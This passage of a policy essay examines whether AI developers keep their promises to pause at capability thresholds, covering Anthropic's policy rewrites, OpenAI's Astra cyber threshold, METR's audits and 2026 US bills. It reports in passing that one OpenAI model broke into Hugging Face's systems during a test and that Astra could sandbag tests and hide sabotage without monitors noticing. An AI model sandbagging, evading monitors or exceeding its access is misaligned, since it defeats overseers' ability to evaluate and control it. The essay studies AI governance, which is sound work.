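The outcome was therefore "limit moved before it was reached". But Anthropic moved the limit when it could no longer measure well how close it was to reaching it, and version 3.0 removed the AI R&D-4 threshold altogether. Anthropic had never specified most of the safeguards for the higher levels, so nobody could have shown that it lacked them.

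### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics and supporters of the rewrite disagree more about what Anthropic had led people to expect than about whether it should pause. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic quoted by thezvi, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and he wanted the company held to account. He thought Anthropic had benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because people who worried about its work criticised it less.

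In Anthropic's defence, every version of the policy allowed for revision. The first version also let the company loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, if the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, but that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread belief that the pause was binding.

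These exceptions only partly excuse the change. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival had reached the threshold or was about to, while the third lets Anthropic reach the threshold first and continue. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed and which has no exception for competition.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the rewrite but became more positive. They argue that Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the last, partly because they had already thought a real pause unlikely. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover unreleased models that the company uses internally.

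They worry, though, that a company would attract far less attention by publishing a report admitting high risk and carrying on than by breaking an explicit promise to pause. They also worry that other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

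thezvi is more pessimistic and concludes that Anthropic now makes only "statements of intent", but gives it credit for admitting this before it had to choose. That credit seems fair. A rule changed in the open, before a breach, does less damage to trust than one changed quietly on the eve of a release. Still, this is how a time-inconsistent promise usually fails. Anthropic gained support when it made the promise, and found it too expensive as the moment to keep it approached.

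### What happened when the promises were tested

The table covers the main public cases. "Written criterion" means a policy already in force called for the action, and "fresh judgement" means the company decided without one.

| Case | What decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2, 2019 | Fresh judgement | Stopped for another reason, then released |
| Anthropic's self-copying threshold, 2024 | Policy rewrite | Limit moved before it was reached |
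| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | Written criterion, applied as a precaution | Reached and restructured |
| Anthropic's general pause, February 2026 | Policy rewrite | Limit moved before it was reached |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fresh judgement | Stopped for another reason |
| OpenAI halts training for two weeks, summer 2026 | Fresh judgement after an incident | Stopped for another reason, then resumed |
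| OpenAI's Astra, August to September 2026 | Written criterion | Reached and restructured |

#### Safeguards switched on in time

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the stricter level 3 safeguards. This was a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that it could. The company credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters. This is plausible, because it could not have released such a model under its own rules without them.

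Eight days before the release, Anthropic had relaxed the safeguard's requirements. Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people tricking the model into giving harmful answers, not from a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a developer can make a condition easier to meet by changing the safeguard as well as the threshold.

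A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's second Risk Report. Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk but still rated it no higher than "low". The nearest label is "reached and waived", since a required protection was incomplete and the company carried on, although nobody granted a waiver because nobody knew one was needed.

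#### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

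OpenAI was already dealing with a separate incident, in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test. OpenAI responded by halting reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed that the company's largest planned training run was on hold.

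OpenAI's two-week halt was a fresh judgement made in response to the break-in, not the result of a model crossing a threshold. The Astra restrictions followed the written criterion. The two measures overlapped in time, so it is hard to tell how much difference the criterion made. OpenAI had just seen one of its models attack another company, and would probably have tightened its controls on a model that was better at hacking even without a framework. But the threshold gave it a reason to act on test results before Astra had caused any harm, and to tell the public straight away.

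The precautions delayed work and used extra computing power. OpenAI required the strictest isolation for work involving Astra, and a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitors flagged a serious problem and staff could not dismiss it within 30 minutes, the team was expected to pause the activity.

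OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

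Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt". It never stopped all work on Astra, and some training continued under the new controls. On a strict reading, it should have stopped development until it had a Critical standard, but on a looser reading it complied by writing the standard at once and allowing only work that met it.

OpenAI did miss a related target. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI therefore decided much of what the Critical safeguards should be after it already had the model and wanted to release it.

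The safeguards may also have been weaker than OpenAI hoped. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that Astra broke security rules less often in ordinary tests, but monitoring was one of the protections the company relied on to justify the release.

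#### Models held back without a rule

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, four years before it published its first framework. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was very good at finding software flaws. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not require this restriction because it had no threshold for hacking.

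Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their training in 2026 after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The companies seem to have responded more to visible danger than to a threshold. A company that decides case by case can respond to dangers its policy did not anticipate, but outsiders cannot tell in advance when it will act or what would persuade it to resume.

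OpenAI now seems to want firmer rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It has since called for limits that no developer could pass without first showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its own pause hurt its competitive position, and it has not yet specified the first limit or how a developer would pass it.

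### Can outsiders check?

Anthropic must seek an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, can also request one. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports more often than these rules require.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

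They were much more critical of the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more cautiously.

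The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

For its next review, METR used extensive private data to assess the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

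Cotra argues that audits are limited for now because companies rarely make precise claims about risk that an auditor could disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Better access won't solve these problems. METR also cannot order a halt. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether the evidence is good enough to continue.

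## How far does the record of state programmes carry over to AI pauses?

State programmes have seldom stopped when they reached a limit, and most of the differences between them and AI development make an AI pause even less likely. Developers reach their limits by succeeding, the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, rivals may carry on, and experts dispute the tests. The main difference that makes a pause more likely is that a developer can lift it later, so starting one means giving up less than cancelling a telescope does. Several American proposals would let the government order a halt, but none of the bills in Congress had become law by 4 December 2026.

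### When the breach is a success

An AI model crosses a capability threshold by getting better, often in a way that customers will pay for, whereas a state programme breaches a cost cap by doing badly, and its supporters then have to defend something more expensive than they promised. A model that can find software flaws without help, for example, is dangerous in the wrong hands but also useful to every company with software to protect.

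An overrun raises the remaining cost of a project, which counts against finishing it, whereas a new capability raises the value of the model. A developer that considers only its own interests therefore has more reason to continue after breaching a stopping criterion than before, which makes obedience to the criterion less likely.

In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called promises to halt at a given level of AI capability "if-then commitments". He argued that they let people who disagree about whether AI will soon be dangerous agree on what to do if it is. He treated voluntary promises as a step towards rules that governments could enforce.

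He is probably right that this makes promises easier to get. But a sceptic who signs believing that no model will ever cross the threshold has not really accepted what they would lose by stopping, so the promise may also be harder to keep.

Danger attracts attention that an overrun does not. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These were government interventions, though, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would obey its own rule.

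### Who bears the harm?

A cost limit protects the government that pays for the programme, and the government can enforce it by withholding payment. A capability threshold mostly protects people outside the AI company, who can't enforce it this way because they aren't paying for the work.

Suppose a developer would gain 100 by continuing, but the expected harm is 300, of which the developer would bear only 15. It gains 85 by continuing, while everyone together loses 200. If the courts made it pay for 120 of the harm, it would stop. One bill in Congress would extend developers' liability in roughly this way, but no company can pay damages for a catastrophe beyond what it owns.

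The contrast with state programmes is real but easy to exaggerate. Officials who waive a cost cap are also spending other people's money.

### Rivals who may carry on

A state programme with only one sponsor ends if that sponsor stops, whereas customers of an AI developer that stops can go to a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among leading developers that progress may need to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because even without China, Elon Musk would never agree to one. Although supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, Axios has since reported that Musk backed a call for one in September.

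Governments have sometimes stopped a programme while a rival continued. The United States cancelled its supersonic airliner in 1971 while Britain and France were building Concorde, and it lost little. But nobody expected Concorde to help its makers design the next airliner several times faster. AI developers fear that a rival's model could speed up the development of its successor in something like this way, so the airliner case gives only limited reason to expect that an AI developer would pause while a rival continued, or would lose little if it did.

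Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way round the problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. They study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards are good enough.

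The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Under the first three, a developer could refuse to join, and one refusal could be enough to prevent a pause, just as one government could block the cancellation of the A400M. A contract between competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law. A law requiring the pause avoids both problems within one country, but it does not bind foreign developers.

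At least one AI company has slowed its work despite competition. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No threshold or incident had required the delay, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

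The delay may have set Anthropic back less than that suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, and he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, the episode is weak evidence that a company would accept a pause that made it fall behind its competitors.

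### Pauses that can end

A cancelled state programme loses its engineers and suppliers and is expensive to restart, whereas an AI developer that pauses keeps its staff and its model and can go on selling older models. Developers are therefore more likely to obey a stopping criterion, at least if it requires only a short pause. OpenAI could halt some of its training for two weeks without permanent loss.

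A long pause is more like a cancellation, because researchers may leave for companies that are still building. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder. He finds "pacing" more promising, where governments would adjust the speed of development to how well society could cope. But he thinks nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice.

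An AI pause may be easier to lift too soon than the cancellation of a state programme. Supporters of a cancelled collider have to win a new vote to restart it, while people who want to resume work on a paused model may need only a favourable test result.

### Counting money and inferring danger

A stopping criterion based on tests for dangerous capabilities is less likely to be obeyed than one based on cost overruns, because an overrun shows up in the accounts, while a developer can always find a reason to doubt an unwelcome test result. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), which Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, wrote in a personal capacity, separates the ability to judge risk from the ability to hold development back. The Pentagon usually had decent evidence of its overruns but lacked the will to stop, whereas an AI developer may lack both the evidence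 and the will.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes making a halt depend on whether auditors accept a developer's argument that its model is safe. Westover says nobody yet knows how to make that argument convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

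One answer is to limit something easier to count, such as computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and then move computing power from capability research to safety work and customers. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement by AI) by about a year.

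A cap like this is much closer to a cost limit and would have some of the same faults. It measures effort rather than danger, and a company could relabel capability research as safety research, much as managers moved costs and quantities to avoid a breach. It also needs thorough monitoring. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on research by using unmonitored computing power.

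### Who would decide under the 2026 proposals?

The proposals differ most in what happens if nobody acts. The last column of the table is inferred from who would hold the power to stop.

| Proposal | Condition | Who measures | Who decides | Default | Who could waive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Continue | Nothing to waive |
| White House accord, September | No binding limit | Auditors hired by each company | Each company | Continue | Each company |
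| Amodei's power to block, November | Unacceptable risk to the public | Companies, outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government | Continue unless blocked | The government, by not blocking |
| Amodei's waiting period, November | A significantly more capable model | As above | A qualified agency | Wait 60 to 90 days, then continue | The agency could lengthen it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A model judged dangerous | Independent organisations | A Commerce Department regulator | Continue unless blocked | The regulator, by not blocking |
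| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | A Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval | The regulator, by approving |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | No release below the standard | The department, by loosening the standard |

#### The letter and the accord

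The July letter contains no stopping criterion. Its signatories, 1,224 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a future slowdown and were not asking for an immediate one. A government that supported the effort would still have to choose a limit and someone to enforce it.

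The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. According to Reuters, six companies had agreed by 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may find problems that the companies would rather ignore, but, like Britain's gateway reviewers, they cannot stop anyone.

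#### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's training, internal use or release. The essay also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

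The waiting period would initially suspend work without anyone having to prove that a model was dangerous, though somebody would still have to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The wait would end automatically, so an agency that did nothing would be allowing the work to go ahead.

Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because the wait would apply to each new model in turn. His figures assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

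Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland thinks the same milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress. The rule is easy to check if outsiders can see how the company uses its models, but nobody can enforce it.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise lacks most of what a stopping criterion needs, because it depends on the company's own belief and he names no limit or outside judge.

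#### The bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It has the firmest default of the three, because a release would be blocked if officials did nothing. The 2009 change to the US weapons cost law also made stopping the default, but officials could still override it with a signature. A licence may be harder to obtain if the official who signs it has no stake in the model, whereas Pentagon officials usually had a stake in the programmes they approved.

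The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grew, or how much a company put into developing them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

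Those emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of these would not apply until the middle of 2028.

The bills are at an early stage. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill led by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revised version. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have more power.

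### Would companies capture the rules?

Critics use "regulatory capture" for two fears. The first is that large companies will support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the phrase to Amodei's November plan. One reply is to exempt small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act's requirements varied with a developer's size.

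The second fear is that companies will obtain rules they can easily meet. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law.

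Amodei's November essay was stronger on some of these points. He wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on both but still considered Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

One remedy is to take the decision away from companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for binding government standards with mandatory independent audits. Such standards would help, but the Pentagon's record shows that a public official can be as reluctant to stop as a company.

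### Would there be too many false alarms?

Some pauses would probably be unnecessary, and a sensible rule might have to accept them. Suppose a two-month delay costs $2 billion and a disaster would cost $200 billion. If the delay would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. But if the risk were only slightly above that level each time, almost 99 out of 100 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary.

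Officials who had seen ten pauses bring no visible benefit would be under political pressure to relax the rule before the eleventh. Short, routine delays such as Amodei's waiting period should withstand this pressure better than dramatic halts, because nobody has to declare an emergency each time.

Westover raises the opposite concern, that a threshold may stop development too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He would rather slow down now, for example by banning the use of models less than six months old in AI research. He also argues that a company's promise to stop later is hard to believe, and that accepting a costly delay today would show it is serious. Kydland and Prescott's argument about time inconsistency supports this point.

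### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can risk slowing down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, having more computing power will increasingly be like having a larger workforce. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and could steal American companies' methods.

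By rough arithmetic, the effect of an American cut in capability research depends heavily on whether each side pools its computing power. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for this research. If both countries did the same, the American advantage would be nine to one. If only American companies then cut their share to 15 per cent, it would fall to about two to one. But if four equal American companies worked separately while China pooled all its computing power, the same cut would take each company from more than twice China's research capacity to about half of it.

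Parrack considers whether China might pool its computing power and whether export controls on chips might fail. Both possibilities matter more the longer a pause lasts. A wait of 60 to 90 days looks feasible on these figures. Lifland thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than any American lead could cover, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

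A developer could also do more safety work without slowing its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes the extra computing power from its customers. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 per cent in another, without delaying any capability. The starting risks are assumptions, and 51 per cent is still terrible. But the best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

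### Is judgement safer than a fixed rule?

A fixed rule can fail to cover dangers that its drafters did not foresee. No threshold prompted OpenAI's two-week training halt, for example. Westover thinks that ideally a competent body would continually decide which research was safe, but he doubts that people could agree on such a body or write it into law.

The usual argument for committing early is that the people who would later judge whether to stop want to continue. Gan's model gives another reason. Among the simple rules he tested, a company lost little by fixing its safety spending before it knew how well the safety research would work, except when safety work also made models more capable. This exception could be large, since a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

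A rule can leave room for judgement in one direction only. Under Amodei's waiting period, the agency could extend the wait, and a law could forbid shortening it. Officials could then respond to an unexpected danger, but a company could not persuade them to reduce the minimum. The Nunn-McCurdy Act instead gives officials discretion to let a programme continue when it would otherwise be terminated.

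### If a government built the AI itself

A state-run AI programme would be the closest match to the historical cases. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to build artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would have a single sponsor, a yearly budget and large contractors, so the record of waivers and rebaselining would apply to it almost directly.

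A state AI programme would remove some of the obstacles to pausing that companies face. If it replaced the private developers, no domestic competitor could take its customers, and the officials in charge would at least answer to the people they put at risk. They could also treat each large training run as a review gate and release no money for it until evaluators had approved the plan. Most of the run's cost would still be unspent at that review, as it was when NASA stopped its GEMS telescope, although the data centres would already have been built.

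But the evaluators would probably work for the department that wanted the model. A government that had started a crash programme to beat China could also easily certify that the programme was essential to national security. Secrecy would make outside checks harder. The government might even exempt the programme from the usual review gates, as the Pentagon did with missile defence.

An ordinary cost cap would not help much either, because the programme could stay within budget while its models became dangerous. The programme would need a separate capability threshold, and officials would have to judge it using the same disputed tests that companies use now.

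The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for AI pauses. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up the attempt, but hardly anyone followed him. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb that July. A government that built AI to stay ahead of a rival might likewise continue after the rival dropped out.
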